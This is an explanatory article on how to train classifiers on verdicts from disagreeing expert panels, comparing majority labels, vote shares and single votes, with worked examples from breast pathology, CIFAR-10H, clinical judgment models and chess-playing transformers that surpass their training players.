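# Training a model on a divided expert panel: imitating the panel or surpassing it

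## Divided experts, training labels and what it means to surpass a panel

In supervised learning, a model learns from cases that come with answers attached. For medical images, essays or legal claims, the answers usually come from people, often a panel of experts who judge the same cases. Panel members disagree, so anyone who trains a model on their verdicts (one expert's answer on one case) has to decide how to handle the disagreement. That decision affects whether the model reproduces the panel's judgments, including its mistakes, or becomes more accurate than the experts.

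Disagreement among experts has been measured carefully in breast pathology. Atypical ductal hyperplasia (ADH) is an abnormal growth of cells inside a milk duct. Low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) can look almost the same under the microscope, but doctors treat it as a cancer, with surgery and in many cases radiation. *Atypical ductal hyperplasia bordering on ductal carcinoma in situ* (Tozbikian, Brogi and colleagues, 2017) reports on 105 women whose lesions lay on this border. Five specialised breast pathologists independently reviewed the slides and chose between benign, ADH and DCIS. All five agreed in 30% of cases, four in 42% and three in 25%. In the remaining 3%, no diagnosis got three votes.

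A larger panel can still split almost evenly. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* (El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues, 2024), thirteen breast pathologists looked at one digital slide from each of ten cases and decided whether the cells were atypical. They split seven to six on two of the slides. Under British screening guidelines, a woman whose cells show no atypia returns to routine screening, while the atypical diagnosis in question leads to another biopsy procedure and, if that finds no cancer, a mammogram every year for five years. Both research teams chose their cases for difficulty, so these rates do not apply to ordinary slides.

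When three pathologists diagnose a slide as DCIS and two as ADH, the slide is a split, a case on which the panel's verdicts differ. Somebody has to choose its training target, the label or distribution that the model is trained to reproduce. Using the majority label, DCIS, discards two experts' opinions. Using the vote share, the fraction of the panel behind each answer, keeps them, at 60% DCIS and 40% ADH. A target that spreads probability over several answers like this is a soft label. One could also use a single expert's verdict or drop the slide, but dropping splits removes the cases on which a second opinion is most useful.

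The rule for combining experts' votes can greatly change the labels a model is trained on. In *Deep learning from multiple experts improves identification of amyloid neuropathologies* (Wong, Tang and colleagues, 2022), five experts labelled the same 20,099 images of brain tissue for deposits of amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. The researchers made five label sets from those votes. The loosest rule labelled an image as showing a given kind of deposit if at least one expert had marked it, and the strictest required all five. For cored plaques, one kind of deposit, all five experts agreed on only 11% of the images that anyone had marked, and 44% were marked by just one expert. The loosest rule therefore labels about nine times as many images as showing cored plaques as the strictest does. When the team trained a separate model on each expert's labels, the models disagreed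 with one another in much the same pattern as the experts.

### From verdicts to a model's answers

A classifier takes a case and returns a probability for each possible answer. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the target, computes a number called the loss that grows with the mismatch, adjusts the model's internal weights a little to shrink the loss, and repeats this over many cases. The usual loss for the job is cross-entropy:

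$$H(t,m) = -\sum_y t(y)\,\ln m(y)$$

Here $t(y)$ is the probability that the target gives to answer $y$, and $m(y)$ is the model's. If the target is "DCIS", the sum reduces to $-\ln m(\text{DCIS})$. A model that gives DCIS a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, a model at 0.6 has 0.51, and a model at 0.1 has 2.30. If the target is the 60–40 vote share instead, the model at 0.9 has a loss of 0.98 and the model at 0.6 has 0.67. That is the lowest possible loss for this target, because cross-entropy is always lowest when the model's distribution equals the target.

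The formula does not include the patient's actual condition, which affects the model only through the target, and a wrong target counts as much as a right one. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) analyses the simplest version, in which a randomly chosen expert labels each case, the data are unlimited, and the model can fit any function. The learned probabilities then equal the unweighted average of the experts' probabilities.

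One way to get an answer from a model's learned probabilities is to sample, which means drawing an answer at random according to those probabilities. A model at 60–40 in favor of DCIS then answers DCIS six times in ten. A setting called temperature, $\tau$, changes these odds, usually by raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. At $\tau = 1$ nothing changes. At 0.5, 60–40 becomes 69–31, and at 0.1 it becomes roughly 98–2. At temperature zero the model always gives its most probable answer. Low-temperature sampling therefore turns a narrow lead into a near-certain reply, and two copies of the same trained model can give quite different answers on the same slide if their users set different temperatures.

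### Why experts split

Some disagreement comes from slips, such as overlooking a cluster of cells or misreading a measurement. A slip is an independent error if it doesn't make other experts more likely to err on the same case. A vote tends to remove such errors because the other experts probably got the case right. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters err independently and each is right more often than not, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as voters are added. By the same theorem, if each voter is wrong more often than right, every added pair of voters makes the majority less accurate.

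A shared error is a mistake that many experts make on the same case for a common reason, so voting does not remove it. Experts can share an error without talking to each other if they learned from the same textbooks or if the evidence available to all of them is misleading. Economic advisers in 2007, for example, held similar theories and saw the same safe-looking bank balance sheets. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, a study of language models that learn from simulated experts, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume that shared error is normal outside a person's own field, where people often hold the same misconceptions. They do not measure this, but it is hard to dispute.

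The third source is ambiguity, where a case, as asked, has more than one defensible answer. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes variation, where annotators differ for valid reasons, from error, where a label is given for an invalid reason, and proposes a way to tell them apart. Pathology has many disagreements that may be variation. Ghofrani, Tapia and Tavassoli sent practising pathologists a questionnaire that described a duct partly filled with a sieve-like growth and lying next to unmistakable DCIS. Of the 230 who replied, 56.5% called the duct ADH and 43.5% called it DCIS. They were given a written description rather than a slide, so they could not have disagreed because some missed a feature on the slide. They placed the boundary between ADH and DCIS differently, though some may have misapplied an existing criterion (pathologists usually say DCIS once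 the abnormal area exceeds 2 mm or involves two or more duct spaces). Among the thirteen experts of El Sheikh and colleagues, some took loss of polarity, meaning that the cells no longer line up in one direction, as a sign of atypia, while others took it as a sign against atypia.

Later outcomes do not always settle who was right, either. At a median follow-up of 37 months, four of the 105 women in the study by Tozbikian and colleagues had developed a further carcinoma in the same breast. The majority diagnosis in all four had been ADH, the less serious diagnosis, but four cases are too few to show that the majority was wrong.

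### Five experts and 1,000 cases

In real data, the three sources are mixed in unknown proportions, but they can be counted in an invented panel. In this example, five experts judge 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers.

- On 700 cases each expert is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others.
- On 200 cases a common misconception leaves each expert right with probability only 0.3.
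- On the remaining 100 there is no single right answer, and each expert is equally likely to give either one.

A single expert gets $700 \times 0.8 = 560$ of the first group right and $200 \times 0.3 = 60$ of the second. That makes 620 of the 900 answerable cases, or 68.9%. The majority is right when three, four or five experts are. Three of the five can be right in ten different combinations, four in five and all five in one, so on the first group the chance is

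$$10(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 + 5(0.8)^4(0.2) + (0.8)^5 = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.9421$$

and on the second

$$10(0.3)^3(0.7)^2 + 5(0.3)^4(0.7) + (0.3)^5 = 0.1323 + 0.0284 + 0.0024 = 0.1631$$

Multiplying by 700 and 200 gives about 659 and 33 correct verdicts, so the majority gets about 692 of 900 right, or 76.9%. The last three columns of the table count the vote splits, whichever answer wins.

| Group | Cases | One expert right | Majority right | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
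|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 700 | 560 | 659 | 230 | 291 | 179 |
| Common misconception | 200 | 60 | 33 | 34 | 78 | 88 |
| No single right answer | 100 | – | – | 6 | 31 | 63 |
| All | 1,000 | 620 of 900 | 692 of 900 | 270 | 400 | 330 |

Compared with a single expert, the majority vote gets 99 more cases right in the first group and 27 fewer in the second. The experts still reach their verdicts separately in the second group, but the misconception they share makes each of them more likely to be wrong on the same cases. The effect is visible across all 900 cases. An expert picked at random is wrong on 31% of them, but on the cases that expert gets wrong, a second expert is wrong 45% of the time. If the same five experts, each still right 68.9% of the time, had erred independently across all 900 cases, their majority would have been right on about 740.

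The 3–2 column is the opening slide's predicament in numbers. Of 330 such splits, 179 come from slips alone, 88 involve the misconception and 63 have no right answer to find. On the 267 that do have one, the majority is right about 170 times. The vote count is identical in every one of them. Nor does unanimity guarantee much: on about 34 answerable cases all five experts agree on the wrong answer. (The overall division of 27%, 40% and 33% is not far from the 30%, 42% and 25% among the real pathologists, but many other mixtures would produce similar figures.)

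### Four standards for beating humans

"Better than the experts" can mean several things, and the score to beat on the invented panel differs between some of them. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, an essay with a small formal model, distinguishes four standards for "superhuman". Let $a(q)$ be the correct answer to question $q$, $\bar a(q)$ the computer's answer, and $\hat a_i(q)$ the answer of person $i$ out of $m$. Each standard sets a maximum for the computer's error, $E[(a(q)-\bar a(q))^2]$, which is the squared distance from the truth averaged over questions.

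| Standard | The computer's error must not exceed | Whose error that is | Score to match in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i E[(a(q)-\hat a_i(q))^2]$ | the average member's | 620 |
| Medium | $E[(a(q)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \hat a_i(q))^2]$ | that of the averaged answer | 692 |
| Strong | $\min_i E[(a(q)-\hat a_i(q))^2]$ | that of the best member overall | 620 |
| Super-strong | $E[\min_i (a(q)-\hat a_i(q))^2]$ | that of the best member on each question | 866 |

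These formulas correct two mistakes in the essay. It divides a sum that runs to $m$ by $n$, and its last line takes the minimum over signed errors, which would select whoever guessed highest. With two answers coded 0 and 1, one person's squared error is 0 or 1, and its average is the error rate. The average of five such answers is a vote share, which becomes an answer only when one takes the majority, and this gives the score of 692. The weak and strong scores are the same because all five experts are equally good (in any single run the luckiest of them would score about 634). The score of 866 is the number of cases on which at least one expert is right.

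Cunningham points out that neither the medium nor the strong standard is always harder to meet. In the example, the majority easily beats the best member. But if one member of a panel is right on 95% of cases and the other four are each right on 55%, all independently, the majority is right on only about 74%. A computer that is right on 80% would then pass the medium standard and fail the strong one.

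The essay mentions only that pair, but the medium and super-strong standards cannot be ranked for numerical answers either. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 90 and 110. Each is off by ten, but their average is exactly right. A computer that answers 105 is closer than either person but not as close as the average, so it passes the super-strong standard and fails the medium one. This cannot happen in cases with only two possible answers, because a majority is right only if some member is.

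Research on imitation mostly uses the strong standard. Zhang and colleagues say that a model achieves transcendence when its average reward on test cases is strictly higher than the best single expert's, and Abreu and colleagues adopt this definition. Cunningham thinks an imitator can pass the first three standards by cancelling noise and combining specialities, and that only the super-strong standard requires something more, such as better prior assumptions about the world than the humans had. The invented panel supports the first part of his view. A program that only counted the five votes would score 692, higher than any member, but would still miss 174 cases that at least one member got right.

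## What a model learns from majority labels, vote shares and single votes

The vote-counting program that scored 692 needs five experts for every new case. A trained model answers without them, so its score depends on what it learned from their votes on earlier cases. The training target for each earlier case could be the majority label, the vote share, or the vote of one expert drawn at random.

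Take a case $x$, and suppose that the training data contain many cases that the model cannot tell apart from it, each with its own votes. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the average loss over these cases equals the loss against their average target $\bar t$. The model with the lowest loss therefore predicts $\bar t$, because cross-entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar t,m)=H(\bar t)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar t\,\|\,m),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar t\,\|\,m)=\sum_y \bar t(y)\ln\frac{\bar t(y)}{m(y)}$$

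The entropy $H(\bar t)=-\sum_y \bar t(y)\ln \bar t(y)$ depends only on the labels, so training cannot change it. The other part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the model's distribution equals the average target and positive otherwise.

The average target for single votes is $\bar f(y|x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i f_i(y|x)$, where $f_i(y|x)$ is the probability that expert $i$ of $k$ answers $y$. Vote shares have the same average, because a share is the average of several votes. Majority labels average to the probability that $y$ wins the vote.

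The table applies this to the invented panel, assuming plenty of training cases of each kind.

| | Single vote or vote share | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer, 700 cases with independent errors | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Probability of the right answer, 200 cases with a common misconception | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Probability of each answer, 100 cases with no single right answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
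| Sampled answers right, of 900 | 620 | 692 |
| Most probable answers right, of 900 | 700 | 700 |

The model's most probable answer is the same under all three targets, and it is right on the 700 cases and wrong on the 200. This beats the vote counter's 692 because the model has learned from many similar cases and no longer depends on how five particular votes fell. The target does change the model's confidence, and therefore the answers one gets by sampling. Majority labels raise confidence on both kinds of answerable case, so on the 200 the model puts 84% on the misconception instead of 70%. In this example, cross-entropy against the right answers is 0.44 for vote shares and 0.45 for majority labels, so the gain on the 700 and the loss on the 200 nearly cancel.

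With other panels, vote shares and majority labels can favour different answers. Suppose two experts always answer A, while the other three each independently answer B 80% of the time and A otherwise. A gets 52% of the votes on average, but B wins the majority when all three choose it, which happens 51% of the time. The top answer is therefore A by vote share and B by majority label, by a narrow margin in each case.

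### Single votes give the same objective with noisier steps

If single votes and vote shares lead to the same predictions, it might seem not to matter which one the training program uses. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, work out what does differ. Let $p$ be a case's vote share and $q$ the model's distribution. For a vote $y$ drawn from $p$, the expected loss is

$$E_{y\sim p}[-\ln q_y]=-\sum_k p_k\ln q_k=H(p,q)$$

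which is exactly the loss against the vote share. The difference lies in the individual training steps. A model computes its probabilities from raw scores, one per answer, and each step moves these scores against the gradient of the loss. With the vote share as target the gradient is $q-p$. With a single vote it is $q-e_y$, where $e_y$ has a one at the drawn answer and zeros elsewhere. The two gradients agree on average, but the single-vote gradient has a larger expected squared length:

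$$E_{y\sim p}\|q-e_y\|^2=\|q-p\|^2+1-\|p\|^2$$

Suppose the model already predicts 60–40 on a case with a 60–40 vote. The vote share gives a gradient of zero. A single vote for the leading answer gives $(-0.4,\ 0.4)$, and a vote for the other gives $(0.6,\ -0.6)$. Weighted by 60% and 40%, these average to zero, but each step still moves the model. The extra term is $1-0.36-0.16=0.48$. It is zero on a unanimous case, so all of the added noise comes from cases where the panel is split.

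### Why exact imitation cannot beat the best member

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model which samples from the averaged distribution never scores above the best expert. Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for answering $y$ on case $x$, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An expert who answers according to $f_i$ has an expected reward of

$$R(f_i)=E_x\Big[\sum_y f_i(y|x)\,r(x,y)\Big]$$

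with the average taken over the test cases. The trained model samples from $\bar f$. Substituting its definition and moving the average outside the sum gives

$$R(\bar f)=E_x\Big[\sum_y \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^k f_i(y|x)\,r(x,y)\Big]=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^k R(f_i)\le\max_i R(f_i)$$

A model that imitates the panel exactly gets the panel's average reward, which cannot exceed the best expert's. In the set of 1,000 cases, each expert is right on 68.9% of the answerable ones, so the imitator is too. When the experts are less evenly matched, the imitator does much worse than the best of them. For example, with one expert at 95% and four at 55%, it would be right 63% of the time.

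The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to label every case. Otherwise, the weights in the average can vary from case to case. For example, two specialists might each be always right in their own half of the cases and guess between two answers in the other half. Each would score 75%, and so would a model trained on their verdicts on randomly assigned cases. If each specialist labeled only the cases in their own half, the same training would produce a model that is always right. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted mixture might surpass the panel, but leave this to later work.

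The proof assumes unlimited data, a fully flexible model, and that every possible case has some chance of appearing in training. Real training sets are finite, so a model has to extrapolate from similar cases, which can remove some of the experts' errors or add new ones. The proof also assumes sampling at temperature one, and sampling at a lower temperature can remove the cap on the model's performance.

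Using majority labels avoids the cap before training starts. These labels score 692, although no individual panel member scores above 620. A model trained on them can match 692 when it samples its answers.

The cap also applies only to rewards for single answers. Cross-entropy scores the whole distribution, and a model that imitates the panel's average can achieve a lower loss than any member without giving more right answers. Suppose one expert puts 90% on the right answer to one question and 10% on the right answer to another, while a colleague does the reverse. Each has a mean loss of 1.20. Their average puts 50% on the right answer both times, for a loss of 0.69, but answers sampled from it are right half the time, as often as either expert's.

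### Experiments on hard and soft labels

Researchers have compared these targets mostly on crowd workers, because few expert panels have labelled enough cases. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 judgments on 10,000 small, blurry photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. About 51 people sorted each picture into one of ten categories, such as cat, deer or truck. The team trained eight kinds of image classifier, once on CIFAR-10's original single labels (hard labels) and once on the workers' vote shares (a dataset they named CIFAR-10H).

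Training on vote shares instead of hard labels improved accuracy a little and cross-entropy a lot. On 50,000 other CIFAR-10 pictures, average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% and cross-entropy fell from 0.7 to 0.5. On pictures of less closely related things, such as an ibex counted as a deer, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4% and cross-entropy fell from 2.9 to 1.8. The models trained on vote shares were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. But the hard labels did not come from the same workers, so the experiment changed both the source and the form of the labels.

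In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) derived both targets from the same votes. They used 1,103 CIFAR-10H pictures chosen to cover all levels of disagreement, 3,700 texts that people had rated for politeness, and 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI. For each ChaosNLI pair, 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers trained a small classifier on top of a fixed, already trained network, ten times for each target.

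| Dataset | Votes per case | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, vote shares | KL from the votes, majority labels | KL from the votes, vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H subset | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |

All three reductions in KL divergence are statistically significant, but the accuracy gain is significant only on ChaosNLI. The paper reports an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but the figures in its table average about 20%. The 32% figure matches the reduction on the image dataset alone. Models trained on vote shares also tended to be uncertain about the same cases as the annotators. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between model and annotator uncertainty rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still weak. Singh and colleagues conclude that where annotators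 legitimately disagree, the vote share is the correct target rather than an estimate of one. That conclusion depends on the disagreement reflecting real ambiguity, and KL divergence from the votes cannot show whether it does.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh used CIFAR-10H to compare training on vote shares with training on single votes drawn from those shares. They trained a standard image network from scratch on 80% of the 10,000 pictures and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times per method. In the single-vote version, they drew a new vote for every picture at the start of each epoch (one pass through the training set). Calibration error in the table is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

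| Training target | Cross-entropy against vote shares | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.728 | 85.7% | 0.070 |
| Vote share | 0.510 | 86.9% | 0.019 |
| New random vote each epoch | 0.505 | 87.0% | 0.019 |

Training on vote shares and training on random votes perform about equally well, as expected from their shared objective. Majority labels give nearly four times the calibration error but lower accuracy by only about one point, which is roughly how much it varies between runs. As a check, the two researchers shuffled the vote shares among the pictures, and accuracy fell to 12%. The benefit therefore comes from matching each picture with its own votes, not from softer labels in general.

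Training also works better when the program draws new votes often. When it kept each drawn vote for 5, 10 or 50 epochs, cross-entropy against the vote shares rose from 0.50 to 0.55, 0.61 and 0.67 respectively. With limited data, a network that sees the same vote repeatedly starts to fit that vote rather than the distribution it was drawn from. Someone with only one verdict per case cannot redraw, so the equivalence between single votes and vote shares helps them little unless they have a great many cases.

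All these experiments measure success mainly by agreement with people, which doesn't show whether a 60% vote share means a 60% chance of being right. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) treats the vote share as an estimate of the probability of the true label and defines calibration error as the distance between the two. On the invented panel's answerable cases, the majority is right in 64% of the 3–2 splits, 79% of the 4–1 splits and 87% of the unanimous votes. The 60% and 80% shares happen to be nearly calibrated, but the 100% share is 13 points too high, almost entirely because of the common misconception. A model can therefore reproduce the votes perfectly and still be overconfident about the truth.

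### What three to five votes can estimate

CIFAR-10H has about 51 votes per picture, more than any ordinary expert panel can provide. With five votes, a share can only be a multiple of 20%. If 80% of all pathologists would call a slide DCIS, five chosen at random will all call it DCIS 33% of the time, split four to one in favour 41% of the time and split three to two in favour 20% of the time. The majority will go the other way the remaining 6% of the time. The standard error of the share is 18 percentage points, compared with 6 for 50 votes. Agreement among five also does not prove much about the profession, because even if 45% of pathologists would dissent, five chosen at random would all give the majority answer 5% of the time.

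A few votes per case can give a good estimate of the average vote share over many similar cases. At five votes per slide, a thousand slides that look alike to the model provide 5,000 votes, enough to estimate the average share to within about one percentage point. This works only if the model can recognise which slides are alike. If it does not detect the feature that divides the experts, it averages their split votes on slides with that feature together with their votes on other slides.

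A test on hate speech shows that soft labels may achieve little when each post has only a few votes. Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024), in *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, trained a language model on about 42,000 posts with one to five votes each. Soft labels made the model slightly better calibrated and hardly changed its F1 score, an accuracy measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. The researchers had hoped it would have low confidence on disputed posts, but its confidence mostly stayed high. Some of that confidence was already in the target, because they made the soft labels with a function that exaggerates leads in the vote counts, turning a 3–2 vote into 73–27 rather than 60–40.

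Gheibi and Ghazizadeh simulated small panels by drawing 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per picture from the CIFAR-10H shares. With five votes, training on the observed share gave a cross-entropy of 0.586 against the full shares, and training on single votes redrawn from that share gave 0.560. Single votes did better at every panel size, but none of the differences remains significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Vote-share training also did worse with 50 votes than with 25 (0.563 against 0.539), so chance variation in these figures must be about as large as the advantage of single votes.

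### The argument for majority labels

If a lesion is either cancer or not, there is little reason to train a model to reproduce the two mistaken votes out of five. Majority voting removes many such errors before training. *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022) reports that it greatly lowers the proportion of wrong labels when several people label each case and each seldom errs.

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, mathematically compare training on every vote with training on only the majority label. They assume that a straight boundary separates two answers and that each labeller is more likely to be right the further a case lies from it. A model estimates the boundary from $m$ votes per case. If it correctly assumes how the chance of a mistake falls with distance, the variance of its estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/m$ with all votes and to $1/\sqrt m$ with majority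 labels. Going from one vote per case to 25 therefore reduces the variance roughly 25-fold with all votes and five-fold with majority labels. Majority labels also inflate the model's confidence, more so as voters are added. If each of 25 labellers is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 85% of the time, and the model learns the higher figure.

Using every vote loses its advantage if the program's assumption is wrong, or if labellers differ in reliability and the program does not account for how. More votes per case then hardly reduce the variance, while majority labels keep their $1/\sqrt m$ improvement. This is the best argument for majority labels, because nobody knows exactly how a real panel's mistakes depend on the case.

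Defenders of soft labels reply that even where one answer is true, a 3–2 vote is weaker evidence for it than a 5–0 vote, and a majority label erases the difference. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, tested this on tweets about Covid vaccines, with one to three annotators each, and on articles debunking Covid misinformation, with one to six. They assumed one true label per text and tested mostly on texts where annotators had agreed with high confidence, so the answer was fairly certain. For each annotator, they gave 0.7 of the probability to the chosen answer and spread the rest over the others, then averaged across annotators. These soft labels raised the F1 score over majority labels from 70.2 to 71.0 on the tweets and from 67.1 to 68.2 on the articles. Calibration error fell from 0.24 to 0.17 on the tweets and from 0.21 to 0.16 on the articles. The F1 gains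 are small, and the scores varied a lot between test subsets, so the better calibration is the more convincing result.

Both sides mostly consider independent errors. Cheng and colleagues assume that every labeller is more likely to be right than wrong on every case, which rules out a shared misconception. Someone who suspects a shared misconception but needs definite answers can train on vote shares and take the model's most probable answer. On the invented panel, this gets as many cases right as training on majority labels and leaves the model less confident in the misconception.

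## How a model can beat every member by cancelling errors and combining specialities

At a low temperature, a model can do better than exact imitation allows, because it gives the panel's leading answer more often than the panel does. The table shows this effect on the invented panel for a model that has learned the average vote shares exactly.

| Temperature | Right on the 700 cases with independent errors | Right on the 200 cases with a common misconception | Right of 900 |
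|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 560 | 60 | 620 (68.9%) |
| 0.5 | 659 | 31 | 690 (76.7%) |
| 0 | 700 | 0 | 700 (77.8%) |

Lowering the temperature helps here only because the misconception affects a minority of cases. Lowering it from one to zero gains 0.2 correct answers for each case with independent errors and loses 0.3 for each case with the misconception. If the misconception affected more than 360 of the 900 cases, the lower temperature would make the model worse.

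### Low-temperature sampling as a vote

Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the experts. But a majority vote counts each expert's favourite answer, whereas low-temperature sampling adds up the experts' probabilities and picks the answer with the largest total. Suppose two experts each give the right answer 45% of the time, and the other 55% of the time one gives wrong answer A and the other gives wrong answer B. Each favours a wrong answer, but their average puts 45% on the right answer and 27.5% on each wrong one.

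Their Proposition 2 states when a low temperature is enough to beat the panel. Let $\hat f_{\max}$ be the model that always gives its most probable answer, and $\hat f_\tau$ the same model sampled at temperature $\tau$. Then

$$R(\hat f_{\max})>\max_i R(f_i)$$

holds if and only if there is some $\tau$ between 0 and 1 such that $R(\hat f_{\tau'})>\max_i R(f_i)$ for every $\tau'$ from 0 up to $\tau$. The proof is short. As the temperature falls towards zero, the sampled answers converge on the most probable one, so the reward converges too. (Zhang and colleagues use an unusual temperature formula, with probabilities proportional to $e^{q_y/\tau}$, where $q_y$ is the learned probability of answer $y$. It turns 60–40 into 55–45 at temperature one, but the limit at zero is the same.) A low temperature therefore helps only if the panel's leading answers are already better than the best expert's.

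Propositions 3 and 4 describe two situations in which they are. Proposition 3 concerns a single expert who picks uniformly at random among all possible answers with probability $\rho$, and otherwise answers correctly. If $\rho$ is strictly between 0 and 1, the correct answer is the most probable in every case, and a model sampled at a low enough temperature beats the expert.

In Proposition 4, each of $k$ experts is always right in their own speciality and guesses uniformly elsewhere. The specialities don't overlap and together cover all cases, and the test has to include cases from at least two of them. With one right answer among $|\mathcal Y|$ possible ones, the averaged probabilities are

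$$\bar f(\text{right})=\frac{1}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k\,|\mathcal Y|},\qquad \bar f(\text{each wrong answer})=\frac{k-1}{k\,|\mathcal Y|}$$

For five experts and ten answers, this gives 28% to the right answer and 8% to each wrong one. If the specialities are equally large, each expert is right on 28% of all cases, while the model at temperature zero is right on all of them. This works only because the guesses spread the wrong votes evenly.

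### Models of a single expert

Proposition 3 has a counterpart in practice. In *Who Said What* (2017), Guan and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Before training, they changed some of the training labels to a random wrong digit, and each image kept the same label throughout. With correct labels, their best network misclassified 1.01% of the test images. With half the training labels wrong, it misclassified 2.29%, and with 80% wrong, 8.23%.

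When 80% of the labels are wrong, the right digit has a fifth of the labels and each wrong digit has about 9%. At 90%, all ten digits would be equally common and a network could learn nothing from the labels. The result depends on the mistakes being random. If most labels on pictures of a 4 had been 9, a network would have learned to read 4 as 9.

Psychologists had studied human judges in much the same way decades earlier. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed ratings from 29 clinical psychologists who had judged how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, 861 psychiatric patients seemed. The psychologists saw only each patient's eleven scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted the ratings from the scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. The table gives correlations with those diagnoses.

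| | Psychologists | Formulas fitted to them |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Best | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Pooled ratings of all 29 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the formula agreed better with the diagnoses than the psychologist had. Even formulas fitted to a tenth of the patients won 72% of the comparisons on the rest. Goldberg splits the difference between the formula's correlation $r_m$ and the judge's correlation $r_a$ into a gain and a loss:

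$$r_m-r_a=G R_e(1-R_s)-C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Here $R_s$ measures how well a linear formula predicts the judge's judgments, and $R_e$ measures how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnoses. $G$ is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and $C$ is the correlation between their errors. The gain comes from removing the judge's inconsistency, and the loss comes from discarding any sound judgment that a linear formula cannot express. With the average values ($G=0.68$, $R_e=0.46$, $R_s=0.77$, $C=0.08$), the gain is about 0.07 and the loss about 0.05.

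Pooling the ratings worked better than modelling one person at a time. Modelling the pooled ratings added nothing, because averaging 29 people had already removed most of their inconsistency. The best individual formula matched the best psychologist, which neither the pooled ratings nor their formula did, but nobody could have identified it without the diagnoses. Goldberg also quotes a warning from two earlier psychologists, Cronbach and Gleser, that if judges share a misconception about what a score means, a formula fitted to their judgments will contain it too.

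At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's ratings of applicants correlated 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the same students, while a formula fitted to the committee's ratings reached 0.25. The psychologist Robyn Dawes notes in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that the committee's figure is based on only 23 students. When he first published the result in 1971, he gave much the same explanation as Goldberg, that a judge follows sound principles unreliably and a formula extracts those principles.

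A year later he took this back. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) tried formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each score should count for or against. He did this 10,000 times on each of five prediction tasks. On average, the random formulas beat the formulas fitted to judges on three tasks and lost on two, while formulas with equal weights beat the fitted formulas on all five. For the Oregon students, random weights reached 0.39 and equal weights 0.48. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from adding up relevant scores consistently, and little from anything specific to the expert. Similarly, a network trained on a panel's verdicts may beat the experts because its built-in assumptions suit the task, rather than because it has learned the experts' skill.

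Dawes knew of one published exception. Libby had asked 43 bank loan officers which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and they were right on 74% of firms, against 72% for formulas fitted to their judgments. Goldberg then rescaled the financial ratios, many of which had very lopsided distributions, and 72% of the formulas were more accurate than their officers. In *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), Karelaia and Hogarth analysed 249 tasks using the same kind of equation as Goldberg. Across this literature, formulas have on average been more accurate than the judges they were fitted to, with a larger advantage when accuracy is measured against an objective outcome.

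### Chess players with limited ratings

Chess provides a test with many experts and an independent measure of skill. Zhang and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network used in language models, on games from the chess site Lichess. Each model had 50 million parameters and was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. It learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three different strengths, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

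At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though elsewhere the paper gives the first model's rating as about 1450. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500.

After about move 15, hardly any position occurs twice, so the network can pool votes only across positions that it represents in similar ways. Zhang and colleagues plotted these internal representations and found that they reflect which side is winning, even though the network never received an evaluation of any position.

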